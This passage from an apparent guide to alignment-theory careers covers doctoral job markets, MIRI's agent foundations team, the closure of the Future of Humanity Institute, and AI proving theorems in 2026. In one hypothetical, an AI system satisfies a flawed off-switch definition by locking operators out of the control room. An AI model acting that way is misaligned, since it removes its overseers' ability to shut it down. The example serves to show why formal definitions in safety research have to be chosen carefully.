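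Hiring committees have to decide what kind of researcher the applicant is. Mathematics departments often hire to fill a gap in one area. The American Mathematical Society sorts dissertations into 13 categories, and alignment theory could fall under logic and computer science, probability, statistics or "other". Computer science departments hire many people in AI, but a theorist can seem too mathematical for the AI group and not deep enough for the theory group. Philosophy departments usually advertise for a specialism. An alignment theorist could apply for posts in decision theory, formal epistemology or the philosophy of AI, but would also have to show that they could teach ordinary philosophy courses.

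Few employers outside universities want the theory itself. ARC is very small, and Resolution mainly wants experienced researchers. Most graduates who leave academia therefore have to find a different kind of work, which is easiest in computer science.

### What happens to new doctorates?

The American Mathematical Society's figures are detailed but old. In *Report on the 2017–2018 New Doctorate Recipients*, Golbeck, Barr and Rose (2020) count 1,960 new PhDs in mathematics and statistics. About 30% were in postdocs, which are temporary research jobs. In late 2018, 100 were still looking for work, about 6% of those whose status was known.

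More recent numbers come from NCSES, the US government's centre for science and engineering statistics, which surveys people as they finish their degrees. The table shows its results for mathematics beside figures for computing and philosophy.

| Subject | Who is counted | In universities or postdocs | In other work | Still looking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (NCSES) | 811 graduates of 2024 | 40.7% postdocs, 16.9% other university jobs | 10.5% | 29.6% |
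| Computing (CRA) | 1,515 US graduates in the 2025 survey | 32.2% | 67.1% | 0.7% |
| Philosophy (Zhao) | 5,521 jobs held by people who graduated from 2015 on | 40.5% permanent, 41.9% temporary | 17.6% | Not included |

According to NCSES's *Mathematics and statistics research doctorate recipients, postgraduation plans by sex*, 27.4% of new mathematics PhDs, excluding those in statistics and applied mathematics, had a definite job other than a postdoc. Of those, 61.7% were going to universities or colleges, and 31.4% of that group had a tenure-track post, the kind that can become permanent. So about 5% of the mathematicians (43 of 811) had a tenure-track post, compared with about 10% in statistics. Most mathematicians who eventually become professors must therefore hold at least one temporary job first.

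The 29.6% were still looking for work when NCSES surveyed them, and NCSES points out that some people find a job soon afterwards, so the figure is not an unemployment rate. The American Mathematical Society asked later in the year, which probably explains much of the difference between its 6% and the more recent figure. The market may also have become harder. NCSES reports that, not counting postdocs, 256 of the 350 mathematicians and statisticians who went straight into jobs in 2004 were going to universities. In 2024 it was 260 of 675, so the number taking university jobs barely changed while the total taking jobs nearly doubled.

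Postdocs can delay this problem without solving it. *A Discrete–Time Model of the Academic Pipeline in Mathematical Sciences* (2026) describes them as a transition between training and permanent employment. It notes that only some people with doctorates pursue academic careers, and even fewer get permanent faculty posts. Grant cuts also make postdocs harder to fund. Scientific American's *Math Is Quietly in Crisis over NSF Funding Cuts* described a 72% reduction in federal funding for mathematics in 2025, while the American Mathematical Society was offering $1 million in emergency grants.

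Computing looks much safer. The Computing Research Association (CRA) found that 61.7% of graduates with known outcomes went into industry and only 11 people (0.7%) were unemployed. But the outcomes of another 578 were unknown. If none of them had a job, unemployment would be 28%, which is very unlikely, but the true rate could easily be several times 0.7%. The survey also relies on departments to reply, and on average 73% of American institutions do, according to the National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025).

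Academic jobs in computing are less secure than the low unemployment rate suggests. CRA's *Taulbee Survey 2025* followed a fixed group of departments and found that they had 6.6% fewer assistant professors than the year before, but departments expected to hire about 11.5% more assistant professors the following year.

The philosophy figures cover up to a decade of graduates, so they include people who have had years to find a permanent job. They may also understate the number outside universities, because Zhao's team builds its database partly from public web pages and finds it harder to trace people who have left academia. Graduates who leave academia are about as satisfied with their jobs as permanent academics, and temporary academics are the least satisfied.

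None of these sources reports alignment theorists separately. Even if ten of the 811 mathematicians had been alignment theorists and all ten were still looking for work, the overall rate would have been less than one percentage point higher than if they had done as well as everyone else. The figures show roughly what a student can expect if employers treat them as an ordinary mathematician, computer scientist or philosopher. A student whose thesis interests nobody outside the agenda will probably do worse on the academic job market. In industry the topic may matter little, since many employers care more about programming and statistics.

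### MIRI's agent foundations team

A researcher at a nonprofit doesn't need to impress a hiring committee, but depends on one organisation continuing to support the agenda. MIRI, for example, made agent foundations its main focus in 2013. It turned to more engineering-heavy research between 2017 and 2020, and announced in a January 2024 strategy update that it would put policy and communications first.

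MIRI's agent foundations team, which included Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, left at the end of June 2024. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had originally backed the team, had come to doubt that such work would produce significant results before AI became very powerful. MIRI (2024) explained in its newsletter that it had considered changing the team's focus, or letting it become an independent group that used MIRI's legal and administrative structure but had its own funding, before deciding that parting ways made the most sense.

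MIRI seems to have stopped funding agent foundations because its leadership had too little hope in it, not because the research was bad. A MIRI employee gave this reason in reply to readers, but still thought the existence of agent foundations did more good than harm. Another employee, commenting on the fundraising appeal of MIRI (2025), thought the team had produced a lot of good research that had influenced how others think about agency. A researcher can therefore do the job well and still lose it because the employer's forecast about AI has changed.

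Supporters tried to find the team a new home. A group called AFFINE applied to a funder on behalf of several former members but received relatively little, and the researchers mostly had to apply for money separately. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski wrote that he had been out of work for a little over a month and had not secured a grant. Dealing with MIRI's decision and then applying for grants and jobs had taken up much of his research time that year. He set up a page where readers could pay him directly, but did not expect it to become his main income.

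After leaving MIRI, Demski kept working on tiling and mentored people through MATS. About two years later, in 2026, he joined Resolution's agent foundations team. Garrabrant left to work independently. Both were already well known in the field. A recent graduate without that reputation might have had to give up the agenda after the same gap in income.

### The Future of Humanity Institute

The Future of Humanity Institute closed on 16 April 2024, even though it was part of Oxford University. The Faculty of Philosophy, which housed the institute, had stopped it from hiring or raising money in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining researchers' contracts.

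When the Future of Humanity Institute closed, its researchers went to different places. Nick Bostrom, the founder, left Oxford and set up a small nonprofit, the Macrostrategy Research Initiative. Anders Sandberg moved to the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, while Toby Ord stayed at Oxford in an AI governance group. Stuart Armstrong, whose work was among the closest to alignment theory, had already left to co-found the company Aligned AI.

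Someone on a fixed-term contract at a research institute has little more security than someone at a nonprofit. Students admitted by an ordinary department were in a better position. Ryan Carey took his doctorate in the statistics department, so he could graduate even if the institute closed.

### How can a student reduce the risk?

The most effective protection is a thesis that also counts in an established field, because that field's reviewers, conferences and jobs don't depend on the alignment agenda. Sometimes this takes almost no extra work. Game theorists already wanted a solution to the grain-of-truth problem, so Jan Leike and two MIRI researchers could publish theirs at UAI, an established conference on uncertainty in AI. More often, the student has to learn a second literature and prove something that matters mainly to its readers. This could plausibly take a year for a problem that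 overlaps with the agenda. For tiling, it could make up most of the thesis.

A student can also reduce these risks by having a co-supervisor with a wider network, who can write a reference, suggest examiners and take over if the main supervisor leaves. Spending half a day every two weeks preparing for and attending meetings would take about 100 hours a year, or three months of full-time work over a five-year doctorate. The arrangement can go wrong if the co-supervisor keeps steering the student towards a different subject.

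Students can also publish theorems that others can use without accepting the agenda. A bound on regret or a faster way to estimate a small probability may interest people who have never heard of infra-Bayesianism or ARC. Rewriting such a result for outside readers and dealing with referees might take two months per paper, though it may add no time if the paper is also a thesis chapter. Other people's citations then give a hiring committee some evidence that doesn't come from the student's friends.

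Finally, the student can choose a doctorate that keeps its value if the agenda fails. This mostly means choosing the right department at the start, and perhaps spending one summer on an internship or learning to program well. *Computer science PhD salaries projected to drop again in 2026* (Ngo, 2026) reports an average projected salary of $121,667 for new American computer science PhDs, down 4.2% in a year but still the highest of any doctoral subject in an employers' survey. Statistics is also a good choice, since 53% of its 2024 graduates already had a definite job outside postdocs, compared with 27% in mathematics.

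Leaving academia is normal for people with doctorates. Karnes reports that only about a third work in academia, based on a survey with more than 25,000 responses from graduates of 75 universities.

Nobody has measured what these protections cost, so the times in this table are rough estimates for a five-year doctorate.

| Protection | Mainly helps with | Time taken from the agenda |
|---|---|---|
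| Thesis in an established field | Reviewers, venues and hiring committees | 12 months, or more for tiling |
| Co-supervisor | References and replacement supervision | 3 months |
| Two widely useful papers | Venues and hiring committees | 4 months, or none if they are part of the thesis |
| Degree with value elsewhere | Jobs outside the field | 3 months |

A student who used all four protections would spend about 18 months on them, if the papers came from the thesis. That leaves 42 of the 60 months for the agenda. Suppose that graduates who find a suitable job spend another ten years on the agenda. The protections are then worth the time if they raise the chance of finding such a job by more than 15 percentage points, which they may well do for someone in a mathematics department. In a three-year British doctorate, they would take nearly half the time, and the student might do better to concentrate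 on the co-supervisor and the choice of department.

Besides losing time, a student who spends a year writing for game theorists may start to prefer the questions game theorists like. One safeguard is to write down beforehand which result the agenda needs and to check every few months whether the thesis still contributes to it.

### Leaving a residency with nothing arranged

Someone with a bachelor's degree who finishes the Iliad Fellowship on 4 December 2026 without having found a grant would have a research proposal and a reference from a mentor who has known them for 13 weeks, but no more income.

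*You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, from late 2024, offers advice for people in this position, though it was written with machine learning in mind. It argues that a doctorate gives about as much freedom as independent research on short grants, and far more stability. It also warns that grants for individuals have become harder to get, and that some employers, especially government agencies, rely on the degree because they can't judge technical ability themselves.

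Many American programs close applications on 15 December, which gives the fellow 11 days to write a statement and find three referees. This is possible; one reader of the advice, with about two weeks left, emailed three potential referees, and two quickly agreed. But a successful applicant wouldn't start until autumn 2027, about nine months after the fellowship ended. At $2,500 a month, living costs until then would come to $22,500, which is more than the fellowship paid in total. A fellow who misses the deadline may have to wait until autumn 2028, although some British programs accept applications in spring from people with their own funding.

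A doctoral student who drops out may have lost three years, compared with only three months for the fellow, but usually has a little more to show for it. American universities often award a master's degree to students who leave after the coursework, and some British students can submit their work for a lower research degree.

Most Iliad fellows are safer than this because they already have a doctorate or are partway through one. A doctoral student can return to the university, and a postdoc can apply for ordinary academic jobs. Talented newcomers who leave a job or turn down a doctoral place to attend are most at risk. Before accepting the fellowship, they should ask their employer for unpaid leave or the university to defer their place for a year.

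## Is a doctorate still worth its years as AI proves more mathematics?

A student who starts an American doctorate in autumn 2027 will probably finish in 2032 or 2033. Some people in alignment think that is too late, because very powerful AI may arrive first and leave human theorists with nothing useful to do. Others worry that AI will do the work the student is learning to do. Someone who fears running out of time should start alignment research now, with whatever training they have, but someone who only fears that AI will take over the proofs might still spend five years training in different skills.

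### How much must training improve a theorist?

One reader of Gleave's defence of doctorates argued against waiting five years to start research if there is an even chance of very powerful AI within ten, because it could arrive in just one. Another replied that research doesn't have to be useful in every possible future, and suggested that if a PhD made someone's research three times as good, it could be worth having half as long to do it. With exactly ten years left, someone who trained for five would produce the equivalent of 15 years of untrained work, compared with ten for someone who started immediately.

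Nobody knows the deadline, so it makes more sense to treat it as random. The simple model below is this reference's own and doesn't come from the literature. Suppose that human theory has a constant yearly chance h of ceasing to matter (strictly, a continuous rate). An untrained researcher produces one unit of useful work a year. A student produces f units a year during T years of training, and k units a year afterwards. The chance that theory still matters after t years is e^(−ht), so the expected totals are

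without training: 1/h

with training: [ f(1 − e^(−hT)) + k e^(−hT) ] / h

Training therefore pays if

k > e^(hT) − f(e^(hT) − 1).

The table shows how large k must be.

| Yearly chance h | Five years, no useful work during training (f = 0) | Five years, half as much useful work (f = 0.5) | Three years, no useful work (f = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.65 | 1.32 | 1.35 |
| 0.2 | 2.72 | 1.86 | 1.82 |
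| 0.3 | 4.48 | 2.74 | 2.46 |

A threefold gain justifies a five-year doctorate if h is below about 0.22, even if the student produces nothing useful during those years. If the student does half as much useful work as an untrained researcher, the limit rises to about 0.32. An even chance of losing everything within ten years means h is 0.07, and a five-year doctorate then needs a gain of 1.41. The ten-year figure is therefore a weak reason to avoid a PhD, unless PhDs improve people's research much less than the reply supposed.

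The choice of thesis matters greatly because it determines f. A student who works on tiling from the second year may produce something useful for alignment before graduating, while one who writes about an unrelated subject will not. The person who suggested the threefold gain generally advised people worried about existential risk against PhDs that don't contribute directly to alignment.

The model leaves out learning on the job, which makes training look better than it is. If the untrained researcher would double their output after five years of practice, every figure in the two five-year columns rises by 1. At an h of 0.2, a doctorate with no useful output would then require a 3.72-fold gain, so a threefold gain would no longer justify it. A doctorate with half as much useful work would require a 2.86-fold gain, so a threefold gain would barely justify it. How fast someone learns outside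 a university probably depends on whether they have a mentor.

The threefold gain is a guess, and the constant yearly chance is unrealistic. People who expect little to change before 2035 have more reason to train than the table implies, and those who expect the decisive period to come in 2028 have less.

AI's ability to prove theorems affects k too. If a model can prove whatever either person asks it to, years of practice at writing proofs add little, and k falls towards 1. But if a trained person gets much more out of the same model, k could be larger than before.

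### How theorists worked with AI in late 2026

A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total length that connects every point in a network, such as the least cable needed to join a group of towns. Computer scientists had a method that finds one in linear time, meaning that the work grows in proportion to the size of the network, but it relied on random choices. The best method without randomness took longer by a factor that grows so slowly that it never exceeds about 4 in practice, and removing that factor was a famous open problem for decades. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz spent roughly two years on it, according to her husband, Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

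On 23 November 2026, *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Khanna, Putterman and Song, 2026) solved the problem named in its title. Aaronson quotes the researchers' statement that OpenAI's model 6.2 Astra generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention". The three researchers carefully checked the argument, then simplified and clarified it. A student in a traditional doctorate would spend years learning to find ideas like these and would treat checking and rewriting as routine.

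Other researchers gave AI a smaller role. For two theorems in *Constant-Round Massively Parallel Algorithms for Approximate MSTs in Metric Spaces* (2026), the researchers developed the ideas in discussion with a model and then verified everything. Models helped with some of the proofs and the writing in *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), and the researchers released files in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Yupan Liu used AI to prove that quantum interactive proofs with two messages are as powerful as those with many more. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, writes that this would have been one of the top complexity results of 2025, but that a few days later he had to remind himself it had happened.

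AI companies also publish proofs that no outside mathematician has helped to write. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that when OpenAI released 372 results on 6 October, nobody appeared to have understood more than a few of them yet. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for much of her career. OpenAI's proof came with a Lean certificate, but she found the paper impossible to read without AI help. She had to ask a model what one of the main constructions achieved, and it answered by combining claims from all over the paper. She still thinks there may be a more natural proof.

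Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) write in *Mathematics of the Future* that a language model can now produce a decent mathematical result within an hour, sometimes with no human help. Some of the theory that alignment researchers want, such as debate theory, is very close to this kind of mathematics. A student who has planned a year's work on a well-defined question about debate may therefore find that somebody else has answered it in an afternoon.

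This weakens one of the best protections against the career risks of a niche theory, which is to write the thesis in an established field. The student can still find referees and examiners there, but questions that a whole field recognises are also the easiest to give to a model. The AI Security Institute plans to turn gaps in alignment proposals into well-defined problems. That plan now looks better for alignment but worse for students who hoped to build a thesis by solving those problems. Tiling is a safer topic in this respect, because researchers still disagree about what a good theorem would state.

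### Can AI judge which research is worth doing?

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models can tell good safety proposals from bad ones. A model wrote proposals in answer to questions about AI safety, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers separately scored the proposals for each question, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

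Before the discussions, the preferences two researchers expressed matched only about 53% of the time. Afterwards, agreement rose to 68% for judgements in which the researcher reported strong confidence. Baig and colleagues then kept only the 92 pairs of proposals with scores at least two points apart. They estimate that human researchers agree on these pairs 77% of the time.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the researchers in 60% of the pairs. Random guessing would do at least that well about 4% of the time, and Fable 5 was the best of many models, so even its small advantage over chance is uncertain. It matched the researchers' choice more often, 69% of the time, on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how well each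 one answers it.

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so the results are a poor guide to which model judges proposals best.

The test has several weaknesses as evidence about theorists. All the proposals were for empirical research, and nobody seems to have run a similar test on theoretical proposals. The answers counted as correct were the researchers' opinions, so a model that disagreed with them could have been right. A reader of *TASTE* objected that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, while the models used little computation and couldn't search the web. Both might have judged better with more time.

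Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with human researchers. A student who starts a doctorate in 2027 to learn this kind of judgement is betting that AI will still lack it in 2032.

### Does the theorem say the right thing?

As AI makes proofs easier to produce, choosing definitions becomes more important. Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its definitions, but not that the definitions describe anything people care about.

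Suppose a student wants AI systems that let their operators turn them off. The student's definition requires a system to stop whenever an operator presses the off-switch. A system that locks the operators out of the control room meets this definition, because nobody ever presses the switch. A model might quickly prove that some training method always produces systems that meet the definition. Lean would accept the proof, but operators could still be unable to turn those systems off.

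The student could add a condition that the system's actions must not change the probability that an operator presses the switch. This rules out locking the door, but it also stops the system from warning the operators about a fault in itself, since the warning would make them more likely to turn it off. A better definition would have to distinguish between informing the operators and obstructing them, which is hard to do formally. The student needs to know what the off-switch is for to decide whether a theorem is worth having.

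So the scarce skill is probably shifting from proving theorems to posing problems and checking that the results bear on alignment. Moshkovitz describes a similar possible future for mathematics, in which AI helps people check and carry out their creative ideas. But this doesn't guarantee work for everyone who now trains as a theorist. If one researcher with good judgement can have a model attempt 20 problems at once, a nonprofit may need fewer junior people to prove theorems, and junior people have traditionally developed their own judgement by doing that work.

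AI can also help with definitions. A student can ask a model for the most harmful system that satisfies a proposed definition, and it may well suggest one that locks the door. The student still has to decide whether to reject the definition, but needs less experience to find its faults.

### What universities and alignment programs changed in 2026

Mathematics departments spent much of autumn 2026 discussing how to respond. So far they have mostly produced recommendations, and few have had time to change their formal requirements.

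In September, 24 mathematicians met at Harvard to discuss doctoral programs (Harvard CMSA, *Summit on PhD Math Education in the Age of AI*, 2026). According to D'Agostino's *It Is a Small Math Program* (2026), they recommended that programs train students to explain their work to other mathematicians and to the public, and make this skill an official requirement for the degree.

A second summit in October considered how to judge mathematicians. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) advises departments to stop giving most of the credit to whoever first proves a result, particularly if AI could have produced the argument with little effort. It also advises them to reward people who ask new questions, formalise proofs or make correct AI proofs readable, and to consider such work when admitting graduate students. If hiring committees follow this advice, it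 would help alignment theorists whose main product is a definition.

A group of researchers in symplectic geometry, a branch of pure mathematics, wrote the most detailed advice for supervisors. In Proofs and Prompts' *Recommendations on the use of AI for PhD students and supervisors* (2026), they say that supervisors should check whether AI can quickly solve a proposed thesis problem, just as they would check whether someone has already published the answer. Students may get more open-ended topics than before, and examiners will probably expect more independence and broader knowledge in return. The group also recommends that:

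- students keep a record of their prompts and the answers, and declare any mathematics that came from AI
- the defence leave enough time to establish that the student fully understands every new result
- universities pay for AI tools, so that students with richer supervisors don't have an advantage
- students talk regularly to their supervisor and other mathematicians, and avoid working alone with AI

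Some professors have already changed their rules. Manuel Rivera of Purdue University now requires his doctoral students to tell him whether and how they use AI, according to his *Statement on AI usage for PhD students* (2026).

Students can also take new courses on alignment theory. Aaronson has started one at the University of Texas at Austin. Roth's *Mathematical Foundations of AI Alignment*, at the University of Pennsylvania, covers debate, how to combine many people's preferences, and a formal model of whether an AI system will let people turn it off. Computer science students can now learn this material before choosing a supervisor.

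Dartmouth College will admit no new mathematics doctoral students next year, though it normally takes seven to nine. The college is trying to cut $50 million from its spending, so this isn't necessarily a response to AI. But Dartmouth gives its students unusually thorough training in teaching mathematics, which D'Agostino considers the skill the field most needs to keep now.

Alignment programs have mostly changed how they recruit. For its summer 2026 cohort, MATS gave many applicants for empirical research a test that involved judging an imaginary research direction. About 394 of roughly 600 took it, according to MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* In a similar test, theorists could choose which of several definitions would be worth proving theorems about. Iliad has focused on bringing people in faster.

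### Faster entry or deeper training?

Iliad, which thinks little time may remain, let people apply to all three of its extra cohorts with one form that takes about ten minutes. In the model above, a 14-week fellowship with no useful output makes up for the lost time if it raises a researcher's later output by more than about 8%, even when h is 0.3. The comparison with a doctorate is a little unfair, because Iliad wants people who already have doctoral-level experience. This result is a good reason for a trained mathematician to switch to alignment quickly, but it is less useful for deciding what an undergraduate should do.

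The case for deeper training is that people need technical skill to judge what AI gives them. Rivera argues that students acquire mathematical maturity by struggling with problems alone, getting confused and following dead ends. A student who asks a model for every proof may never learn to tell when a proof is wrong. The symplectic geometers agree that technical knowledge remains essential, although virtuosity may count for less. In Proofs and Prompts' *The Dialectical Theorem* (2026), the mathematicians Thomas Koberda and Alex Kontorovich argue that human expertise could still be valuable even if AI surpasses people at nearly every technical task. They were responding to the advice, now common among doctoral students, to leave graduate school because AI has "solved" mathematics.

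Lean weakens part of this case, since it can find an invalid step more reliably than a student can. The case is stronger for choosing definitions. Trying to prove theorems from a bad definition teaches a student how definitions fail, and it isn't clear that reading finished proofs teaches the same thing. Nobody has compared students who trained with and without AI for long enough to find out.

AI might also make deep training faster. Zhou estimates in *Do You Really Need a Cryptography PhD in the AI Era?* that disciplined, technically strong people can now learn in 12 to 18 months what used to take five years. At an h of 0.2, cutting training from five years to 18 months reduces the required gain from 2.72 to 1.35. Zhou's estimate is one cryptographer's opinion and mainly concerns people who want to build software. Zhou still recommends a doctorate for foundational research, which is closer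 to alignment theory.

A student can combine the two responses by attempting each problem without AI for a week or two, then asking a model to solve it and comparing the approaches. This keeps some of the struggle that Rivera values and leaves more time for choosing problems. Etingof and Gerovitch propose that graduate programs rely less on papers and more on talks, discussion and oral examinations, which would show whether students understand the mathematics they present.

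Students also don't have to commit to all five years at the start. In the United States, they can take courses for two years, see what AI can do by 2029, and leave with a master's degree if the rest of the doctorate no longer looks worthwhile. At that point, they only need to decide whether three more years would improve their work enough to justify the delay. British students have less opportunity to do this, but they risk less time because their doctorates are shorter.
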